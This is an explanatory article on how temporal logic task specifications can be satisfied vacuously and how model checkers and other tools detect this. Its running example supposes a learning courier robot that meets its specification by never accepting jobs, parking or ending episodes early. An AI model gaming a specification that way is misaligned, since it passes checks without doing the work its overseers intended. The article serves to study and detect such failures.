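# Vacuous and trivial satisfaction of temporal logic task specifications

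## How a temporal formula can hold without the task being done

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements over time, such as that an event never occurs, that it eventually occurs, or that it follows whenever another event has occurred. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a way to specify concurrent programs. Engineers have since used it to check hardware designs, and researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (RL, training an agent by trial, error and reward) use it to specify an agent's task. A run of a system either satisfies a formula or violates it, but a run can sometimes satisfy the formula even though the agent did none of the work its author intended. Verification researchers use the term "vacuous satisfaction" for the best-studied form of this problem.

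Take a courier robot in a hospital. A dispatch system offers it jobs, and accepting a job is one of the robot's own actions, so it can also let an offer pass. Its specification is

φ = G(accept → F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision

which reads "whenever the robot accepts a job, it eventually delivers, and it never collides with anything". The left half is a response specification: a trigger (accept) creates an obligation (a delivery, now or later). The right half is a safety clause, a requirement that something bad never happens. A robot that accepts nothing and bumps into nobody satisfies both halves.

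### Traces and operators

LTL formulas refer to the world only through atomic propositions, which are statements such as accept or collision that are true or false at each time step. A labelling function supplies their values. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares this function to a collection of event detectors that fire when a proposition holds. A trace lists the set of true propositions at each step, in order. In the trace {accept}, {}, {deliver}, the robot accepts a job, spends a step on which no detector fires, and then delivers.

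Four operators deal with time:

- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later position. G ¬collision holds on {}, {accept}, {deliver} and fails on {}, {collision}, {}.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later position. F deliver holds on {}, {}, {deliver}.
- X p, "next p": p holds at the following position. X charge holds on {low}, {charge}.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that. (¬deliver) U accept holds on {}, {accept}, {deliver}. It fails on {}, {}, {}, because accept never comes.

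LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, which suit systems with no scheduled end, such as a chip or an operating system. Training episodes do end, so much work in RL uses LTLf, which interprets the same syntax over finite traces. In LTLf, as De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, "always" means through the last position, and "eventually" means by the last position. X p ("next p") is false at the last position whatever p is, because no position follows (a weaker "next" operator is true there). In an example from *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026), a battery that runs low on the final step violates the rule G(low → X charge) because no step remains in which to charge.

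Some familiar formulas lose their usual meaning over finite traces. Over infinite traces, GF p means that p recurs forever, and FG p means that p eventually holds for good. Over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that p holds at the last position. The response pattern G(a → F b) keeps its meaning, but a finite trace gives the courier a deadline. On an infinite trace, the robot can carry a parcel around indefinitely, and an observer can never declare the obligation broken. In LTLf, the obligation is broken if the parcel is still undelivered when the episode ends.

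### Implication

The arrow in φ is material implication, which is weaker than the English "if". The statement a → b is false only when a is true and b is false, so it is equivalent to ¬a ∨ b ("not a, or b"). "If the robot accepts, it delivers" is therefore true at every step where the robot accepts nothing, whether or not deliver is true. Putting G in front requires the implication to hold at every position, which it does on any trace where the robot never accepts.

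The textbook case is a hardware component that must answer requests. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) writes this requirement as G(req → F grant), which holds on any trace where req never occurs, whether or not the component would have granted a request. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant named this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994.

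This is not a defect of the logic, since a rule about accepted jobs should still hold on a shift when nobody offers any. But it matters who controls the trigger. If requests arrive from outside, the component will eventually receive some and must then answer them. The courier robot triggers the rule itself by accepting a job, so it can keep the left half of φ true forever by never accepting one.

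### Four shifts of the courier

Let near mean that the robot is close to a person, and let dock mean that it is parked. All four of these traces satisfy φ under the finite reading.

| Shift | Trace | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Moves among people, accepts nothing | {near}, {near}, {}, {near} | 0 |
| Stays in its dock | {dock}, {dock}, {dock}, {dock} | 0 |
| Ends the episode at once | {dock} | 0 |
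| Accepts a job and delivers | {dock}, {accept}, {near}, {deliver}, {dock} | 1 |

The three empty shifts satisfy the formula for different reasons. The robot that moves among people could have hit someone and didn't, so it met the safety clause in a meaningful way and avoided only the deliveries. The parked robot avoided the deliveries too, and it met the safety clause trivially, since a robot that doesn't move is unlikely to hit anyone. Ending the episode at once works because "always" then covers a single position. This would not work over infinite traces, where the formula must also hold at every later position, so the robot would have to keep avoiding jobs for ever. Only in the shift with a delivery did the robot take on an obligation and meet it. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls such a trace an interesting witness. In the paper's request-and-grant example, this is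 a computation that satisfies the formula and contains a request.

### Vacuous and trivial satisfaction

A formula is satisfied vacuously if it holds and would still hold with some part of it replaced by the constant (true or false) that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. The three empty shifts satisfy φ vacuously because they would still satisfy it if deliver were replaced by false, which would forbid the robot from accepting anything.

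Trivial satisfaction is a broader, informal notion. A formula is trivially satisfied when it holds although nobody did the intended work, whether or not a vacuity check detects this. Vacuous and trivial satisfaction can each occur without the other.

Suppose the specification were only G ¬collision. The parked robot satisfies it, and a vacuity check finds no problem, because the only thing to replace is the collision clause and no trace could satisfy the resulting stronger formula. Or suppose the robot may hold several jobs at once, accepts ten, makes one delivery after the last acceptance and then parks. Since deliver doesn't record which parcel arrived, that one delivery satisfies all ten obligations, even though nine patients are still waiting. The check again finds no problem, because φ would be false without the delivery.

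A clause can also hold vacuously when the agent has done its task. Fionda and colleagues describe a delivery agent under the formula G(req → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge). On a trace where the battery never runs low, the charging clause holds vacuously, whatever else happens. Yet the agent may have served every request, and most people would say it did its job. A vacuity flag therefore describes only one part of a formula on one trace. Whether the task was done depends on what the person who wrote the formula wanted, which the formula may not express.

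### Policies and satisfaction probability

A trace records one episode, while a learning agent produces many. The standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the finite-horizon version that Bacchiani uses, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, a horizon H at which the episode ends, a distribution over starting states, and a labelling function L. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state and, where the horizon is finite, at each time step. Running the policy produces states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, and their labels L(s₀), L(s₁), …, L(s_H) form a trace τ. The satisfaction probability is

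P_sat(π, φ) = Pr[τ ⊨ φ], with τ drawn by running π,

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies". A courier policy that never leaves the dock has P_sat = 1 if nothing can hit the parked robot.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses a small example to argue for maximising the probability of satisfying a formula instead of writing a reward by hand. An agent wants to reach a goal without touching a bad state. The first of its two actions leads through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The second leads straight to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there for ever. The second action is better, since the first never succeeds at the task. Suppose the goal gives a reward of +1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and the agent discounts the future by a factor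 of 0.8 per step. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose the second action. At p = 0.3, no value of r does. Being stuck for ever gives a total penalty of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, so a 30% chance of it gives an expected penalty of 1.5r, which is more than the penalty of r for one certain visit. Raising r only widens this gap. Maximising the probability of satisfying the formula ¬bad U goal favours the second action at every p below 1.

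The argument is good against hand-tuned penalties, but it assumes that the formula captures the task. In Littman's example it does, because the formula requires the agent to reach the goal. The courier's φ requires a delivery only if the robot has first accepted a job.

### From a formula to a reward

RL algorithms need a reward, and the reward for φ can't depend on the robot's current position alone. A robot standing in a corridor at the end of its shift has succeeded if it has no deliveries outstanding, but failed if it still holds a parcel. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add memory to the state so that the agent can track its progress on the task.

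One form of memory is the formula itself. Vaezipoor and colleagues use a procedure called progression, which takes a formula and the current label and returns what remains to be satisfied. Their rule for U yields simple rules for the two operators in φ:

prog(σ, F p) = prog(σ, p) ∨ F p

prog(σ, G p) = prog(σ, p) ∧ G p

Here σ is the set of propositions true at this step, and prog(σ, p) for a plain proposition is true if p is in σ and false otherwise. On the courier's delivery shift the remainder develops as follows:

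- {dock} leaves φ unchanged, because the implication is true and the two G clauses carry over.
- {accept} turns φ into φ ∧ F deliver. The robot now owes a delivery.
- {near} changes nothing, so the debt stands.
- {deliver} clears the debt and the remainder is φ again. The final {dock} leaves it there.

A collision at any point would make the remaining formula permanently false. The training algorithm works on pairs of environment state and remaining formula, and an ordinary reward is enough for these pairs.

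Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of +1 when the remainder becomes true and −1 when it becomes false. This works for a goal such as F deliver, but not for φ, whose remainder is always φ, φ ∧ F deliver or false, and so never becomes true. A G clause can be violated at a definite moment but cannot be satisfied before the trace ends. Abate and colleagues accordingly note that a reward for reaching "true" covers only tasks that an agent can complete in finite time.

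One common repair, for finite episodes, is to check the formula only when the episode ends. Bacchiani's sparse acceptance reward does this, giving a positive reward at the end exactly when the trace satisfies the formula, so maximising it is the same as maximising P_sat. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) similarly treats "never enter the lake" as satisfied, and gives the positive reward, if the agent has not entered the lake by the end of the episode. For infinite traces, the usual repair is a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels and accepts a trace if the machine visits accepting states infinitely often. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) runs such an automaton alongside the environment and gives a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state.

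Under both repairs, a robot given φ starts in the condition that counts as success at the end of an episode, where the remainder is φ with no delivery pending. Accepting a job takes the robot out of that condition, and delivering returns it. Similarly, the accepting state in the simplest automaton for the response clause is the one with no delivery pending, and a robot that never accepts a job never leaves it.

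### A vacuous formula, system, trace or policy

Writers on the subject apply the word "vacuous" to four kinds of object, and a claim about one of them often fails for another.

A formula can be vacuous in itself, before anyone builds a system to check it against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, gives the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant). This formula requires a grant whether or not the system is busy, so it is equivalent to GF grant and the word busy contributes nothing. The paper proves that a formula is equivalent to a harder version of itself in this way exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. The courier's φ is not inherently vacuous, because the delivery shift satisfies φ and none of its harder versions, so each part of φ can matter.

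A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference on any of the system's possible runs. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) explain in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds vacuously in a system that never sends requests and non-vacuously in one that sometimes does. One run with a request is enough to rule out antecedent failure in the system.

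A single trace is vacuous far more easily. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the term to a recorded signal on which the trigger never occurs, and advise engineers not to count such a recording as a useful test. Fisman and colleagues show how low the bar is with the formula p ∨ q. Any one run that satisfies it has p true or q true at the start, so at least one of the two was dispensable on that run, although the formula as a whole is perfectly sound. A vacuous trace is thus no proof of a fault, and a hard-working courier will produce one on every day without jobs. (Armoni and colleagues also use the phrase "trace vacuity", but for a property of whole systems.)

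A learned policy produces a mix of vacuous and non-vacuous traces, so its vacuity should be measured as a proportion. Bacchiani's conditional vacuity score V is the share of a policy's successful traces on which a chosen part of the formula did not affect whether the formula held. Suppose a courier accepts a job on one shift in ten, always delivers it and never collides. As a system, the courier satisfies φ non-vacuously and its P_sat is 1, but its V for deliver is 0.9 because it has nothing to deliver on nine shifts in ten.

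## Detecting vacuous passes by replacing parts of a formula

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction through model checking. A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a temporal formula, searches every state the system can reach, and decides whether the formula holds on all of the system's runs. If the formula fails, the program returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the formula and that the engineer can study to find the bug. If the formula holds, most tools of the 1990s and early 2000s reported only that it held. A positive answer means that the system is correct with respect to its specification, so Armoni and colleagues grant that reporting nothing more may seem reasonable, but some mistakes in specifications and models also produce a positive answer.

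### Antecedent failure

The simplest such mistake is antecedent failure, which Beatty and Bryant described in work on verifying a microprocessor. It affects formulas of the form AG(p → q), where p and q each describe a single state and AG means "in every state that the system can reach". The A comes from branching-time logics, which distinguish "on every run" (A) from "on some run" (E). Antecedent failure occurs when no reachable state satisfies p.

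An engineer can guard against this by writing and checking an extra formula, such as EF request ("some run reaches a request"). Armoni and colleagues believed in 2003 that this was still the prevailing practice in industry, and they mention a tool, FormalCheck, that searched for triggers that never become enabled. Manual checking works only if the engineer remembers to write the extra formula, and it gets harder when the idle part lies deep inside a long specification, where it may not be a trigger.

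Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, automated the search for vacuous passes. In 1997 they reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the part of the model that supplies the system's inputs). Mistakes in the environment are especially deceptive because, as *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* points out, every design passes, even a broken one, if the environment makes no requests. The 20% figure summarises several years of practice at one laboratory, so it is better evidence that vacuous passes were common than of their exact rate.

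### When a part of a formula matters

The IBM method uses two definitions. Let M be a system, φ a formula, and ψ a subformula of φ, meaning any part of φ that is itself a formula. The formula φ[ψ ← ψ′] is obtained by replacing ψ with ψ′ in φ.

- ψ *affects* φ in M if there is some ψ′ for which φ and φ[ψ ← ψ′] have different truth values in M.
- M satisfies φ *vacuously* if φ holds in M and some subformula of φ does not affect it.

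Nobody can apply these definitions directly, because there are infinitely many formulas to try as ψ′. Polarity reduces them to one.

An occurrence of a subformula has positive polarity if it lies under an even number of negations and negative polarity if it lies under an odd number. An arrow adds one negation to its left side, since a → b means ¬a ∨ b. In the courier's φ = G(accept → F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision, deliver is positive, while accept and collision are negative. If p implies p′, then G p implies G p′ and F p implies F p′, and every other operator except negation preserves implication in the same way. Since negation reverses it, counting negations shows whether making a part easier to satisfy makes the whole formula easier or harder to satisfy.

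Suppose ψ is positive. The constant false implies every formula, so φ[ψ ← false] implies φ[ψ ← ψ′] for every possible ψ′. If M satisfies the version with false, it satisfies all the others as well, and ψ does not affect φ. If M satisfies φ but not the version with false, then false is itself a replacement that changes the result, and ψ does affect φ. One more run of the model checker settles the matter either way. For a negative ψ the same argument works with true. The resulting formula is the strengthening of φ for ψ. (Verification papers usually call it a "witness formula", which is easy to confuse with an interesting witness. An interesting witness is a trace.)

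In the courier's formula, replacing deliver with false turns the response clause into G ¬accept, and replacing collision with true turns the safety clause into G false. Replacing accept with true turns the response clause into GF deliver. Over the infinite runs that model checkers use, this requires the robot to keep delivering forever, whether or not it has accepted anything.

It is also enough to test only the smallest parts of a formula, its atomic propositions. If ψ contains a smaller part χ, any change to χ is also a change to ψ. So if no change to ψ affects the result, no change to χ does either. Every vacuous formula therefore contains an atomic proposition that doesn't affect the result, and an engineer can find it by testing one constant for each atomic proposition.

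### Requests and acknowledgements

The formula AG(request → AX ack) requires an acknowledgement at the step after every request. AX means "at the next step, on every continuation".

1. Check the formula itself. If it fails, the model checker supplies a counterexample and vacuity doesn't arise.
2. Choose the part to replace, here ack. It lies under no negation, so the constant is false.
3. Form the strengthening, AG(request → AX false). Every state in these models has at least one successor, so AX false is never true, and the strengthening simplifies to AG ¬request.
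4. Check the strengthening. If it holds, the system never makes a request, and the original formula held vacuously.
5. If the strengthening fails, the model checker returns a counterexample to it, which is a run that reaches a request. Since the original formula holds, an acknowledgement follows at the next step. This run is an interesting witness.

The check requires one extra run of the model checker, on a formula no more complex than the original and often much simpler. Producing the interesting witness takes no further work, because the tool generates counterexamples anyway, and it gives the engineer an example to examine when the original formula passes. Beer and colleagues reported that such examples exposed problems in about 10% of the formulas that had not passed vacuously. In those cases the trigger occurred and the response followed, but the engineer could see from the run that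 something else was wrong.

Their method covered only a class of formulas about all runs in which at most one side of each two-sided operator counts as "interesting", and it tested only the smallest interesting part. In the example that part is ack, so the method never tests request. Three simple systems illustrate the consequences.

| System | Original formula | false for ack | true for request |
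|---|---|---|---|
| Never sends a request or an acknowledgement | holds | holds | fails |
| Sends requests, but the acknowledgement signal is always on | holds | fails | holds |
| Acknowledges each request and is otherwise silent | holds | fails | fails |

Replacing request with true makes the formula require an acknowledgement at every step after the first. The system whose acknowledgement signal is always on meets that requirement, which shows that it isn't responding to requests. The IBM method does not detect this fault.

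### Testing every part

Kupferman and Vardi removed both limits in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Their method works for CTL*, a branching-time logic that contains LTL and the simpler logic CTL, in which AG(request → AX ack) is written. It also tests every occurrence of every subformula, including triggers. However, a formula with n parts can have about n strengthenings, each nearly as long as the original, so the total length to check can grow with the square of n.

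They did not examine whether such a thorough check was practical to run, or whether engineers would find its results useful. Purandare and Somenzi addressed both questions in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002). Their algorithm checks a CTL formula and all its strengthenings together. A CTL model checker works from the smallest parts of a formula upwards and computes the set of states where each part holds. A strengthening differs from the original only on the path from the replaced part to the top of the formula, so the algorithm computes everything off that path once and reuses it. On the path, it uses polarity again. The set of states for the strengthened part either lies inside the set for the original part or contains it, depending on the number of negations above, so the algorithm can use one set to compute the other faster.

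Purandare and Somenzi tried the algorithm on 588 formulas for 88 models, and 470 of the formulas held. Of 2,880 strengthenings, 547 (19%) also held, and these belonged to 100 different formulas. The IBM method applied to 411 of the 588 formulas and found vacuous passes in 34. The thorough check usually took about as long as plain model checking and was occasionally faster.

The extra findings exposed problems in a floating-point multiplier and its environment. The multiplier takes three clock cycles per operation, so its specifications naturally have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q). The IBM method replaces q with false, which reduces the formula to AG ¬p. This fails in the first cycle, where p holds, so the method reports no vacuity. Another of the multiplier's formulas requires a valid output whenever an operation starts with two valid inputs. When Purandare and Somenzi replaced each part of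 this formula in turn, 20 of the 24 strengthenings held. Investigating these, they found that the environment never assigned a value to one of the inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid in every reachable state, so the condition on the inputs was unnecessary.

Some reports were less useful. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise about shared resources, philosophers sit in a circle with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. The specification forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick. It describes a philosopher who holds the right chopstick as being in the state "right" or "both". If the model stores one bit for each of a philosopher's hands, "right or both" just means that the right-hand bit is on, and the left-hand bit is redundant. The vacuity check reports this redundancy, but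 the shorter formula is equivalent to the original and verifies nothing more. Purandare and Somenzi class such reports as noise and consider them acceptable given the bugs the check finds.

The thorough check performed less well at Intel. Armoni and colleagues report run times for seven properties of real processor designs. For six of them, checking all the strengthenings took between 1.06 and 26 times as long as checking the property itself. The seventh had 129 strengthenings, and the checker ran out of time. A bounded model checker, which searches for violations within a limited number of steps, sometimes helped because it is good at finding failures, and engineers hope that the strengthenings will fail. For one property it refuted all four strengthenings in 25 seconds, while the ordinary checker needed four and a half hours.

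To make a large design small enough to check, an engineer prunes it and adds assumptions about its inputs. Sometimes this removes the behaviour that the specification is about. The Intel engineers found that vacuity checks were most effective at catching this mistake.

One of their cases also showed that checking the smallest parts gives the right verdict but a poor explanation. The specification concerned a combination of signals on two consecutive steps, and it passed vacuously because a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed one of the signals. The strengthening for the whole combination made the mistake easy to see, while the strengthening for a single signal inside it was much harder to read. Armoni and colleagues therefore work from the largest parts down and stop wherever a part makes no difference.

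True and false are also drastic replacements. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* mentions research on milder ones, such as replacing AF p ("eventually") with AX p ("at the next step"). A courier that always delivers one step after accepting would satisfy the strengthened formula. That might be useful to engineers, but it would hardly show that the robot had passed without doing its task.

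### Parts that occur more than once

All these procedures replace one occurrence at a time, which gives odd results when a subformula occurs more than once. Armoni and colleagues use the example G(p → p), which is true of every run because any statement implies itself, so p is intuitively irrelevant. Because the formula is equivalent to the constant true, it is also an example of what Fisman and colleagues call inherent vacuity. But replacing the first p gives the strengthening G p, and replacing the second gives G ¬p. Both fail in a system where p varies, so by this test each p matters.

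Replacing both occurrences together fixes this example but creates another problem. The first p is negative and the second is positive, so neither constant makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In G(p → X p), which means "once p is true, it stays true", p obviously matters. Yet replacing both occurrences with true gives a formula that every infinite run satisfies, and so does replacing both with false. A test with constants would therefore classify the formula as vacuous in every system that satisfies it. Armoni and colleagues point out that the difficulty can also arise without repetition. Intel's specification language included "exclusive or", under which even a single occurrence has no fixed polarity.

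Their solution, trace vacuity, replaces a subformula with a new variable x instead of a constant. A system M satisfies φ trace-vacuously if, for some subformula ψ, φ still holds when x replaces ψ, regardless of where x is true on each run. In symbols, M ⊨ ∀x φ[ψ ← x]. To test this, the model checker adds one bit to the model, lets it change freely at every step, and checks φ[ψ ← x]. This doubles the number of states, but many tools represent sets of states by formulas, which gain only one variable. The test gives the expected results in both examples. In G(p → X p), x can be true at one step and false at the next, which makes the formula false, so p affects whether it holds. G(p → p) stays true for every choice of x, so p has no effect on it.

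Trace vacuity is also more stable than the original definition, which allows only formulas as replacements and so depends on which propositions the model includes. Gurfinkel and Chechik illustrate the problem in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* with the formula AG(p → AX p). Suppose a system has a single state, in which p is true, and returns to that state at every step. Any formula that replaces p is then either always true or always false, and the result holds either way, so by the original definition p does not affect the formula. Now suppose the model gains an unrelated proposition q that is true at the first step and false afterwards. Replacing p with q gives AG(q → AX q), which fails, so p now affects the formula even though its own behaviour is unchanged. Under trace vacuity, p affects the formula both before and after q is added, because x, the replacement for p, can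 be true at the first step and false at the next whether or not the model includes q.

Armoni and colleagues still recommend testing single occurrences as well. In p ∧ G(q → p), suppose that q is never true. The second p then has no effect on whether the formula holds, and an engineer would want to know that. A test that replaces both occurrences of p together would miss this, because the formula also requires p at the first step.

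Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity is also unstable in branching-time logics. The formula AX p ∨ AX ¬p means that p is either true in all successor states or false in all of them. In a system where each state has one successor, any x substituted for p has a single next value, so the formula always holds and p counts as idle. Replacing that successor with two identical copies gives a system that no temporal formula can distinguish from the original, but x can now be true in one copy and false in the other, so p counts as relevant. Their definition, robust vacuity, counts a part as idle only if the formula holds for every choice of x in every system that behaves identically. Under this definition, p is relevant in both systems.

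In the worst case, detecting robust vacuity takes time exponential in the size of the problem for CTL, and doubly exponential for CTL*. For LTL, however, robust vacuity is the same as trace vacuity, and detecting it is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking.

The dispute also doesn't affect many everyday specifications. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that the definitions they compare agree whenever all occurrences of a part have the same polarity. Each proposition in the courier's φ occurs only once, so simply replacing any of them with true or false gives the right answer. The choice of definition would matter for a rule such as G(carry → (carry U deliver)), "once the robot carries a parcel, it keeps carrying it until it delivers", where carry has both polarities.

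### Vacuities that interest no engineer

A more practical objection is that an engineer may wait a long time for results of no interest. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) notes that some definitions of vacuity need computationally intensive algorithms, and that published studies report vacuities that the people verifying a system do not regard as problems. Shoham Ben-David, the first author, also co-wrote the IBM report stating that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem.

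The two findings probably differ because the checks differ. The IBM method replaced a single part, usually the response, so it mainly caught triggers that never occurred. A thorough check also reports redundant bits, unnecessary conditions, and systems that do more than their specification requires. Some of these reports reveal bugs, as in the multiplier, and others don't, as with the philosophers' left-hand bit.

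Ben-David and colleagues propose checking for a narrower problem, temporal antecedent failure. It extends Beatty and Bryant's idea from a trigger in a single state to a trigger that unfolds over several steps, which engineers often write as a regular expression (a pattern for a sequence of events). Suppose a rule for the courier begins "if the robot accepts a job and its battery then runs low before the delivery". The robot might accept jobs every day without its battery ever running low while it holds a parcel. A check only for accepted jobs would then find no problem, even though the full trigger never occurs and the rule's requirement is never tested.

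In the experience of Ben-David and colleagues, temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Their method detects it from the automaton that the model checker has already built for the original property, and also reports the reason for the failure. In their experiments, the method added a negligible amount to the total run time.

The narrower check misses the system whose acknowledgement signal is always on. That system sends plenty of requests, so it has no antecedent failure, and only replacing request with true exposes the fault. A courier that never accepts a job is easier to catch, and Beatty and Bryant's original idea is enough. But a model checker can establish that the courier never accepts a job only by searching all the robot's possible runs, whereas evaluators of a learned policy usually have just a sample of its episodes.

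## Checking a specification or a recorded trace without a model

Engineers who train a courier robot rarely have a finite model to search, but they do have the formula and recorded episodes. They can check the formula for vacuity before the robot exists and check each recorded episode afterwards.

### Inherent vacuity

Fisman and colleagues call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to one of its own strengthenings. Detecting this takes only a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether any trace makes a given formula true. A strengthening always implies the original formula, so the two can differ only on a trace that satisfies the original and violates the strengthening. With a new variable x in place of the part ψ, the solver therefore looks for a trace that satisfies

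φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]

If no such trace exists, ψ contributes nothing to φ. Checking a whole formula takes one query for each part.

Fisman and colleagues illustrate this with a beginner's mistake. To specify "if the error signal comes on, it stays on forever", the beginner writes G(error → (error U error)) instead of G(error → G error). But error U error is true whenever error is true now, so the formula holds on every trace. Replacing error with x gives G(x → (x U x)), which can't be false either, so the query has no solution and the check flags the formula. For deliver in the courier's φ, the solver does find a solution, because any collision-free trace on which the robot accepts a job and then delivers is one.

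In practice the redundancy is usually harder to see, often because several people wrote the specification. Suppose one writer requires G(day → F deliver), another requires G(night → F deliver), and a third states that it is always day or night. Together these clauses require the robot to keep delivering forever, day or night, which perhaps none of the three writers intended. Fisman and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, note that the writers may still want to keep the longer version, for instance to refine the two modes separately later. They also cite an experiment on a real hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant, meaning that other formulas already implied them.

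In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) looked for vacuity in GR(1), a fragment of LTL from which tools can build systems efficiently. Their checks cover whole elements of a specification, such as an assumption or guarantee, and single values in a variable's domain. They found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature. They also introduced the vacuity core, which identifies the elements that make another one redundant, so an engineer doesn't have to search the whole specification for the cause.

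Removing the vacuous elements sometimes shortened synthesis considerably. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) describes a reason for this in a related setting, where variables range over infinitely many values. Synthesis tools translate a specification into a game between the system and its environment. If one requirement follows from the others, the translation can lose that fact, and the procedure that solves the game then has trouble recovering it. Removing a redundant clause doesn't change which traces satisfy the specification, though, so if a parked robot satisfied it before, it still does.

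The courier's φ has no inherent vacuity, but a robot that accepts nothing satisfies it vacuously. Fisman and colleagues define a looser check that detects this problem. It requires the strengthened formula to be realizable, meaning that some system can satisfy it whatever inputs arrive, rather than equivalent to the original. Replacing deliver with false in φ leaves G ¬accept ∧ G ¬collision. The robot decides what it accepts, so if it can also avoid collisions, it can satisfy this formula, and the check flags deliver. For a component that must answer outside requests, the same replacement turns G(req → F grant) into G ¬req. No component can guarantee that no requests arrive, so the check doesn't flag grant.

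This check needs only the formula and a list of which propositions are inputs. But a flag means only that some policy could pass without the flagged part, so sound formulas get flagged too. For example, the check flags req in G(req → F grant) because a component could issue grants constantly. In the worst case, the looser check takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as does deciding realizability.

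The verdict can also depend on how an engineer writes a formula. *(¬busy ∧ ack) ∨ (busy ∧ ack)* means the same as *ack*, but a check that replaces both occurrences of *busy* flags only the long version. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) criticizes existing definitions for this reason and proposes one that depends only on a formula's meaning.

### Mistakes in requirements that people write

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested how often such checks catch real mistakes in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies temporal operators with time limits to measured quantities such as speed. The participants were twenty people from a university, with little or no experience of requirements, and ten from industry, who had such experience. Each used a graphical tool to turn ten plain-English requirements for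 a car into STL formulas.

The researchers ran three checks in sequence on 87 of the resulting formulas. Five were true of every trace or of none. Nine of the remaining 82 had a redundant clause, and five of the 73 left after that were inherently vacuous. A program could therefore find a fault in 19 formulas (22%) without any information about the car. The other 68 could still be wrong, because a formula can pass all three checks and describe a different task from the one in the English text.

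One task required the car to exceed a speed of 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds and then to stay above it for 20 seconds. A participant's answer amounted to

F[0,30](fast → G[0,20] fast)

where fast means "speed above 100" and the brackets give times in seconds. The arrow should have been "and". As written, a single moment below 100 in the first 30 seconds makes the formula true. If there is no such moment, the car was fast throughout, so it was certainly fast for the first 20 seconds, and the formula is true again. A respondent with a background in formal logic made the same mistake in a separate online survey that didn't use the graphical tool.

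Checks on formulas can also miss connections between propositions. A car going faster than 100 is also going faster than 80, but a solver can't use this fact if it treats the two conditions as unrelated. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split overlapping conditions into separate speed ranges before running the checks. Without this step, their vacuity check would have missed the redundant condition in "the speed at some point exceeds 100, or later exceeds 80". Similarly, someone has to add to a courier specification the fact that a docked robot can't be in a corridor. Running time was also occasionally a problem. One of the vacuous formulas took 11 hours, though most took far less.

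### Recorded traces

The simplest test on a recording is whether the trigger ever occurred. For each implication in a requirement, Dokhanchi and colleagues check the recording against a new formula that is true only if the trigger never occurs. If the formula holds, the recording satisfies that implication vacuously. The test covers only the period in which the trigger counts. Under "every request in the first 5 seconds gets an acknowledgement within 10 seconds", a request at second 7 creates no obligation, so a recording with only that request still satisfies the requirement vacuously.

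The test was tried on a simulated automatic transmission, using recordings from a tool that searches for inputs that break a requirement. One requirement concerned what happens after a shift from gear two to gear one, but 1,989 of 2,000 recordings contained no such shift, so 2,000 simulations without a violation would have included only 11 relevant tests. Another concerned any shift into gear one, and 1,994 of 2,000 recordings had none. A third applied only when engine speed stayed at or below 4,500 for 30 seconds, and 60 of its 214 recordings were vacuous, a much smaller share. A fourth was vacuous on 1,996 of 2,000 recordings, but that number is hard to interpret because the formula has an arrow where the English has "and".

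Replacing parts of the formula, the standard method in model checking, works badly on single recordings. Dokhanchi and colleagues prove that if a formula contains an "or" once its implications are rewritten, every recording that satisfies it also satisfies a version with some proposition, or its negation, replaced by false. The test therefore flags every recording that satisfies such a formula, even one of a courier that accepts and delivers all day. For formulas with implications, they recommend using only the trigger test.

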